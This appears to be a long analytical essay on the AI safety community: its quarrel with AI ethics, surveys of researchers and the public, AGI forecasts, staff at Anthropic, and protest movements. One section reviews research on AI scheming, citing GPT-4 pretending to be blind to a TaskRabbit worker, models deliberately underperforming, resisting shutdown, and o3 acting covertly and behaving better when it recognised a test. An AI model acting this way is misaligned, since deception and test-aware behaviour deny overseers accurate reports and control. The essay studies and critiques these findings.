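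This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses, but it doesn't show the effect of reading such headlines for years. Participants also didn't divide a budget or write a law, so the experiments didn't test the claims about money and lawmakers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, went further and said the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Its author did notice that Hoes had referred to "sci-fi doom" when publicising the paper, so Hoes was hardly biased in favour of people who fear extinction.

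People who want the public to act on AI may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say the results support this.

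Other critics attack the prediction itself. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examined two widely read works from that year, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and traced both to an old chain of reasoning in which machines rapidly improve themselves, become superintelligent and then turn out to have lethal aims. Much of the dispute over distraction depends on whether that reasoning is sound. Many people would accept giving somewhat less attention to biased software if it is, but otherwise the attention given to the predicted threat is wasted, even if it takes none away from other problems.

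### Critics with circles of their own

Scholars who criticise AI on ethical grounds also look for people who understand them. In *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026), three graduate students describe feeling like outsiders in computer science. An assignment in one data science course required them to delete unusual patients from medical records so that a model would predict insurance risk better. They noticed that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. Later, when they asked whether work on computer vision would end up in surveillance and war, older researchers were kind but advised them to build "ethical" versions of the same tools. Some warned them against becoming merely "the ethics person".

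They eventually found a circle of critical scholars at Stanford's school of education. One of them hosted a reading group on the paper in which Gebru and Torres trace modern AI to eugenics. People spoke slowly, explained their disciplines to one another and were welcome to question the paper's assumptions. On the walk back, the three discussed their alienation together for the first time and realised that their seemingly private frustrations might have a common cause.

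Raman and colleagues' account closely resembles that of a newcomer to LessWrong whose friends don't want to hear about extinction. People around them treated their concerns as naive, and they found a reading group that took those concerns seriously and had a vocabulary for discussing them. The group also drew people from sociology, communication and other fields, which gives it an advantage over a circle of programmers. But its members had come to discuss a paper about the failings of the other camp, and three people's recollections can't show whether anyone there could have argued comfortably that extinction is a serious risk. Raman and colleagues don't claim to describe critical scholars in general.

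### Apes, machines and wishful reading

In the 1960s and 1970s, several groups of researchers tried to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers were thrilled, but some were raising the animals like children and had strong reasons to want the project to work. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed hours of video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long, and in it he was begging for an orange. Funding for the field disappeared soon afterwards.

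Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see a similar danger in research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers don't want. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously, but they point out that most papers reporting signs of scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects very powerful AI soon. Researchers who are already worried may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and colleagues who share the worry may not stop them. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies they examined had passed peer review.

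Their criticisms of the studies are more specific. One is that some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that keeps out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Other studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and when it did, they took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities. The result fits just as well with the explanation that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also think that much of the alarm comes from the frightening stories built around the results. If a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down, and it sometimes finishes the task, a researcher can report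 that it resists being switched off. Nobody would be alarmed by the same behaviour if a model were told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, and it wavered between the two.

They also object when researchers write that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming", because a model may be playing a role set up by the prompt, much as an actor can play a gangster without being one.

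A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and accepted much of it, especially the point that studies claiming to show how often models misbehave need comparison conditions. The researcher made an exception for studies that deliberately look for failures, because a single case, however contrived, is enough to disprove a company's claim that its model never blackmails anyone. The researcher also used the critique's own comparison with actors to defend words like "pretend", arguing that a character in a play does have beliefs and plans, and that users have to deal with the character a model usually plays.

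Later work met some of the objections. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by OpenAI and Apollo Research in September 2025, compared the same models before and after training meant to stop covert behaviour. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of test runs before the training and 0.4% after it. The tests were still artificial, but a before-and-after comparison is much stronger evidence than an anecdote. The researchers also found that models behaved better when they recognised a test, so tests like these could make a model look safer than it is, which is the opposite of the worry about apes.

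The claim about groupthink is still a guess. Summerfield and colleagues show that some studies had weak methods and that their authors knew one another, but researchers who don't know one another also publish weak studies. It would be fairly easy to test the claim directly by giving the same transcripts to safety researchers and to other computer scientists, without saying where they came from, and asking each group which ones show a machine scheming.

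### Joining the fields, and what to call the result

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe several ways the two camps deal with each other. Some people try to discredit the other side, and some refuse to discuss the disagreement and call this neutrality. Others share a conference but sit on separate panels, which looks like cooperation but changes little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer what they call critical bridging, in which people state openly where they disagree and work together on problems that both sides already study. They deliberately leave aside the harder task of reconciling the camps' moral and political views.

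Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that would require a model both to resist users who try to get around its safety rules and to treat different groups of people fairly, so that a company couldn't pass by doing only one. They also suggest that conferences have reviewers from both fields judge the same papers. Ethics researchers auditing a lending program could use safety researchers' tools for looking inside models. Safety researchers who want AI to follow "human values" could learn from ethics researchers how to involve the people a system will affect.

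The name of the field is also in dispute. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argued in their 2025 review that equating AI safety with existential risk shuts out people who do safety work for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes anyone who doubts the extinction argument suspicious of safety measures in general. *What Is AI Safety?* would apply the term to any work that aims to reduce harm from AI. It also rejects a narrower definition of safety as a branch of engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether machines might seek power, as well as many proposals for regulation.

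Even the broad definition wouldn't cover all of AI ethics. *What Is AI Safety?* acknowledges that questions about power and legitimacy, such as who has the right to let a machine decide on parole, are not really about reducing harm. An ethics researcher who works mainly on such questions might reasonably refuse to join a field that excludes them. People who fear extinction could instead worry that the definition is too broad, because a company could fix a biased chatbot and announce that it has invested in AI safety.

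*What Is AI Safety?* sensibly recommends judging every project on its merits, whichever camp it comes from, but the camps disagree most about how to judge merit. Suppose one project would certainly spare 10,000 people a wrongful loan refusal, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the second would save 8,000 lives on average if that estimate is right. Many people in AI safety would choose the second project at once, while many in AI ethics would question how the one-in-a-million estimate was made.

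The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI exists partly to bring the AI safety and AI ethics camps together. When Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, they noted that the call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

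## How beliefs compare with those of AI researchers and the public

In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In a later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. Both figures could be true of the same researchers, even though the first supports people who fear extinction and the second supports their critics. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news.

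### A 5% chance and a 3% share

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, an organisation that focuses on existential risk and has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its third survey, in 2023, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published in leading journals or conferences, and 2,778 (about 14%) replied. Half of the respondents put the probability at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so some respondents may have had in mind a future in which everyone survives but machines make the decisions.

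If we take these answers at face value, the typical AI researcher is closer, in relative terms, to the worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project than to the sceptics. The worried group ended at 20%, nearly five times the odds given by a researcher who says 5%. That researcher's odds are about 44 times those of the sceptics, who ended at 0.12%. These ratios are rough because the two projects worded their questions differently.

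The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London. The team ran it in June and July 2024, emailing 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a preprint server. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 people (5.3%) finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260. Of these, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted their answers by hand into about 50 categories. These are the four most common worries, followed by five related to advanced AI or loss of control.

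| Main worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The last five categories add up to 12%, more than any single category. But an answer could count in up to three categories, so fewer than 12% of respondents may have named one of these worries. Some of them weren't expressing fear of a catastrophe. For instance, the example given for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI." Combining other related categories also produces larger totals, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse. So the share of researchers who worry most about losing control of AI is probably above 3%, though still small.

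Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". An open-ended question about one worry can't show that, because people can be concerned about a risk without naming it as their biggest worry. Karanam adds that the 3% isn't the full story, because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

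Anyone who cites the 5% still has to explain the 3%. A 5% chance that everybody dies would mean 400 million deaths on average, and a person who believed in that chance and thought about it often would find it hard to put misinformation first. Some researchers may think the danger is distant or that they can do nothing about it. Others may have answered 5% because they had to give a number and didn't want to rule anything out.

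The samples also differ. AI Impacts contacted people who had published papers at the most selective conferences, while the London team also reached researchers who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. This could explain part of the gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more.

### Complaints about the AI Impacts survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted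 it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions at all. They argue that asking for a probability treats AI researchers as if they had special access to the future, and produces a number that hides how uncertain and divided they are. This is a good objection, because knowing how to train a model doesn't teach anyone to predict what societies will do with it. But it applies equally to researchers who predict that everything will be fine.

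Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which have paid for a good deal of work on AI risk. Katja Grace, who leads its research, replied that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that opinions at AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think". Funders can influence which questions respondents get, though they can't change the answers. The London team has preferences as well. It ends its paper by urging policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Making people choose one worry produces a result that suits this advice.

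Most people didn't reply, which is a harder problem. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers. She suspects that junior researchers and people with strong opinions reply more often, and she noticed that AI Impacts had left out the two main conferences on AI ethics. If researchers who would answer 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be a third, not half. The error could also go the other way, because nobody knows whether worried or dismissive researchers are keener to answer. The London survey has the same weakness, and its response rate was even lower.

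### Does knowledge make people worry?

People in the AI safety community often feel that critics haven't read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this by asking AI experts which ideas they knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. About 10% replied, giving 111 respondents, all with graduate-level training or work experience in machine learning. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which trains AI safety researchers, funded the study and supplied most of the safety researchers who responded.

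In the detailed results, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract has 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to take some of the same steps, such as making sure nobody switches it off. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but in the results section the 21% are those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Some of the 63% must therefore have recognised the name, so more than 21% had heard of it.

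The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field calls the correlation strong in the conclusion.

The difference was bigger for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of people who knew the term agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But roughly 26 people knew the term, so the 15% is about four people. The safety researchers also lower the figure. There were probably seven of them, because their average ratings are all exact sevenths. Their average on this statement was 1.29 out of 5, so none of the seven can have agreed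 with it. If all seven knew the term, about four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%. That leaves a gap of 20 points, but it depends on very few people.

Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with AI safety research more than they disagree with its premises. It is equally possible that people who worry about AI choose to read about it. Someone who can define transubstantiation is more likely than average to believe in it, mainly because Catholics learn the word at church. Similarly, a machine learning researcher is most likely to encounter the term "instrumental convergence" on a forum or in a fellowship where people already take the idea seriously.

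The study included an experiment that might have separated the two explanations. Each person read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested the effect of a few minutes of reading, which is a poor guide to the effect of years of it.

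Longer exposure to the arguments doesn't seem to persuade people reliably either. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project were exposed to them for two months and kept their views. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found that how much members of the public said they knew about AI didn't predict how much it worried them. However, only ten of the 403 Americans surveyed in October 2025 called themselves experts, and people can know about AI without knowing the arguments that it is dangerous.

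These results favour the view that worried people seek out the knowledge, though learning the arguments probably also convinces some people. A fair way to test this would be to pay randomly chosen machine learning researchers to take a term-long course on AI risk, taught by both believers and critics, and compare them a year later with colleagues who hadn't.

The safety researchers in Field's sample, in turn, knew less than the academics about some standard machine learning topics, such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how variables depend on one another. They were also much more likely to think that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, averaging 3.57 out of 5 against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. A sceptic could guess that they overrate current methods because they know less about them, but with only seven safety researchers in the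 sample, that guess is no better supported than Field's.

### How soon

Forecasters give very different dates for advanced AI partly because they are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and puts some of the same questions to the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 survey but does not give a response rate. Participants estimated how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and in what year this would happen.

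Experts and superforecasters estimated whether and when a system on sale to the public would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave it an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2047.

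The experts' date of 2050 for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone with the median expert's views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s. However, an AI might become dangerous long before it could outperform a good lawyer, accountant and teacher, and before a panel agreed that it had. The same experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as agriculture did, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans.

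| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year AI reliably completes 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest such task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

Here "reliably" means an 80% success rate, and the hours are how long the task takes a human expert. The figures come from METR's tests of leading models. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the experts'. Forecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had also underestimated progress, so a person who expects faster progress than the panel does isn't obviously unreasonable.

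People in the AI safety community who publish forecasts have been changing them in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks well-known forecasters from 2023 to 2026. In 2025, only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date for AGI earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, also reported slightly earlier dates in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

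They may all have been responding to the same news, since models improved quickly in those months. They also read one another, so some of the agreement may be deference. According to the visualisation, a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her next change will go. If she expects to choose an earlier date next month, she should choose it now.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In their own London survey, from 2024, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Only 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Some of these researchers may have changed their minds since.

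### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and the public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought that by then AI could do at least 80% of their present work. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says the samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

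The two groups also reasoned similarly about unemployment. In both, people who thought AI would do more of their own work expected more people to lose their jobs. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about what would follow.

Anthropic staff have reasons to be better informed about AI than the public, because they watch new models being built and get more out of existing ones. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. Staff also have reasons to be too optimistic, since people who doubted that AI would become very capable would be less likely to join Anthropic, and those who joined have a stake in the company's success.

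The main findings are about capabilities and work, not catastrophe. People with high expectations for AI can be fearful or enthusiastic about it. The London team describes a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Much of the AI safety community would probably also see both, judging by the mixture of despair and hope at the Berkeley Solstice.

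### Worried when somebody asks

American adults are now wary of AI in nearly every survey. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said that AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

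None of these questions mentions extinction, though one in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll came close. In that poll, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys two months later, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In early 2025, 43% of Astral Codex Ten readers were worried about existential risk. The readers' share may be lower partly because they could choose "neutral" and answered a year and a half earlier. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that people who read rationalist blogs are more worried than the general public.

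Survey respondents can easily say they are concerned about one risk and a dozen others as well. Travis M. asked participants to rate 16 briefly described worries about AI. On average, they were at least "somewhat concerned" about all of them except the suffering of AI systems. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. The gradual handing of decisions to AI, the closest worry to a loss of control in the top eight, ranked seventh. The differences among the lower 12 were small, so their exact order means little.

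Job loss was the top concern in a much larger survey of 51,993 Americans, which Anthropic conducted online at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that 64% worried about losing jobs to AI. A Chinese account of the survey, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), adds that respondents considered 20 possible harms and worried far more often about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI acting on its own. Participants in the experiments with extinction headlines likewise thought present harms were more likely.

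The public and the AI safety community can give pollsters the same answer for different reasons. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose greatest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Slower development might please him and an alignment researcher equally. But if AI companies kept building more powerful systems without automating trucks, that would address Theusch's greatest concern and not the researcher's.

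The public also expects less benefit from AI than most experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. In the London survey, 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Many people in the AI safety community share the experts' high opinion of what AI could do and the public's feeling that it is going badly. Unlike most of the public, they think it could go badly because the technology works so well.

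Worry about AI shows signs of becoming more partisan. Travis M. found in October 2025 that political views didn't predict overall concern. A year later, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. The questions were different and the earlier sample was small, so this may not be a real change. If it is, agreeing that AI is dangerous could become a better indicator of which party people support than of whether they have read anything about alignment.

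### Worried people who never join

The community is hard to define by worry about AI, which most Americans express when asked, or by what its members rank first. Effective altruists who answered the 2024 EA Survey were as likely to give a high priority to global health as to AI. Far more people outside the community than in it would probably put extinction first. If 3.4% of American adults did, the same share as among the London team's AI researchers, that would be about nine million people. By comparison, the forum user counted about 1,100 people worldwide working full-time on AI safety in 2025.

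The nine million are hypothetical, because the surveys of the public don't ask people to name one worry in their own words. Even a tenth of that number would be many times the number of readers who answer the community's surveys. Most of these people would never have stated a p(doom), and they might explain the danger by citing a film, a grandchild's future or the greed of technology companies. In McGarty and colleagues' terms, they would be a category and not a psychological group. Unlike them, the community's members share an explanation of how AI could escape control, habitually argue about it in numbers, and have friends or employers who expect them to do something about it.

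Pollsters could measure the category's size by asking the public the London team's open question, and the communities could add it to their own surveys. Everyone would then have answered the same question, which hasn't happened in any of the comparisons so far.

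## Disagreement over strategy, protest and violence

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones on their own. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how some prominent safety researchers turned against the company before the sale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

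Many of the staff inside would have agreed with the protesters about the danger. They disagreed about whether Anthropic makes it smaller.

### Stay inside, lobby, organise or stop

The case for working at an AI company starts from the assumption that somebody will build the technology anyway. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety. Safety researchers at these companies can also study new models before outsiders see them.

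Amodei now thinks AI companies also need to slow down, though not stop training models. He has promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access so they can check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. He also wants companies in democracies to agree to limit the speed of progress, which would need government help because some of these agreements could be illegal. He wants democratic governments to seek a deal with authoritarian ones.

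Whether a worried researcher should join a leading AI company depends on how much the company's place in the race changes the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if their company stays at the front. One thinks the chance would rise to 12% if it dropped out, because less careful rivals would set the pace. The other thinks it would fall to 8%, because those rivals would have one less competitor to chase. Only the first has a good reason to stay at the company, even though both have the same p(doom).

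People who lobby officials point out that a law would bind every company, including those that no conscientious researcher would join. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. But quiet lobbying also makes people suspicious. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, warned in McLean's interviews that outsiders struggle to tell a field that makes back-room deals for good reasons from one that just wants power.

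Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Leicht's approach avoids politics. He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. In his view, the AI safety movement can't match the industry's money, so it needs allies with members who vote.

People who want to stop development can point to admissions by the companies' own staff. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, each step towards one is a gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it. They also have reason to distrust a slowdown that the companies design, because a limit on everybody's speed would probably benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic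 is currently winning that race.

Amodei rejects the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares research on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two would now help a lot. His point about research is fair, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to negotiate treaties and train inspectors, which takes years and doesn't require a capable model.

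### One belief and two decisions about a job

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not call it fake. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must reach superintelligence first.

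Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger didn't resign. A few years earlier, he had told McLean that the best alignment work had become empirical. If he still thinks so, he has a reason to stay where the newest models are.

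Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects similar statements from other researchers. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was unsure how likely literal extinction was, but found the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo asks whether he and his colleagues will do so once Anthropic goes public. But giving up his shares wouldn't produce that 1% improvement, and if his work makes AI safer, resigning would make things worse. The harder problem is that people easily convince themselves a well-paid job is also the right one, and Thomas can't prove he hasn't done so.

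Coxon gave up more than most people who resign over safety. He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its rivals, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. His resignation is therefore better evidence of his expectations about Anthropic than of its past conduct.

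The nine people on Zeteo's list all share Coxon's alarm, while Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, defended Coxon against false claims about his career but rejected his prediction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that Coxon can presumably testify to common thinking at the two companies, though not to what everybody there thinks.

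The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. In a preference cascade, people reveal a view they already held once they see others doing so, whereas in an information cascade they copy others. The two look alike from outside because in both, many people suddenly agree in public. The visitor to Berkeley in 2023 found people hiding doubts about AI companies from their friends, which makes a preference cascade plausible.

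Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. As paddo notes, they agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

### Too close to the companies

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to oppose them and too willing to let machines inherit the future. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

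There is strong evidence that Anthropic and the AI safety community are close. Most of the company's early employees came from that community, and many were effective altruists. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* names Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among its early investors, and Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, funds much of the safety field. Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the share sale has made many staff with effective altruist sympathies very rich. Campaigners who hope for grants from these staff may be reluctant to picket Anthropic.

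Some people in AI safety have also raised concerns about the field's ties to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would really hurt them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in McLean's interviews that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

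But these ties haven't always stopped people from opposing the companies. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. A researcher could test Williams's argument by listing the laws AI companies fought and checking which groups with effective altruist funding supported those laws.

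The charge about handing over the future is harder to support. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi about a man at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, would still be in charge after superintelligence arrived. She found such views troubling but didn't think they were common in AI companies. She also didn't say the man was an effective altruist.

### What turns worry into protest

Most people who fear AI never protest about it. In 2008, the psychologists Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results from earlier studies to find out what leads people to act together. They identified three causes: anger at an injustice, belief that the group can change things, and identification with the group. Each had a moderate correlation with collective action, roughly 0.35, so each alone accounts for about 12% of the variation in it. In their social identity model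 of collective action, identification makes people readier to act, both directly and by making them angrier about what happens to the group and more confident in its power.

Extinction doesn't fit this model easily. If everyone would die, no particular group is the victim, and it is hard to be angry at a probability. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" helps because it describes something companies are doing to other people. Belief in the group's power may be harder to create, since a few hundred campaigners face some of the world's richest companies. John Sherman, who runs a network that warns the public about AI risk, told Transformer that campaigners need to persuade people "that they can make a difference" more than they need to persuade them that superintelligence is bad.

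PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful systems. It holds lawful demonstrations and has local groups, so newcomers can meet other members before doing anything that takes courage. ControlAI, based in Britain, concentrates on politicians. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Each new endorsement gives supporters some evidence that their efforts work, even if no law has followed. Stop AI, in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, and its members have blocked OpenAI's doors and accepted arrest. According to the model, few people will do that unless they identify strongly with the group.

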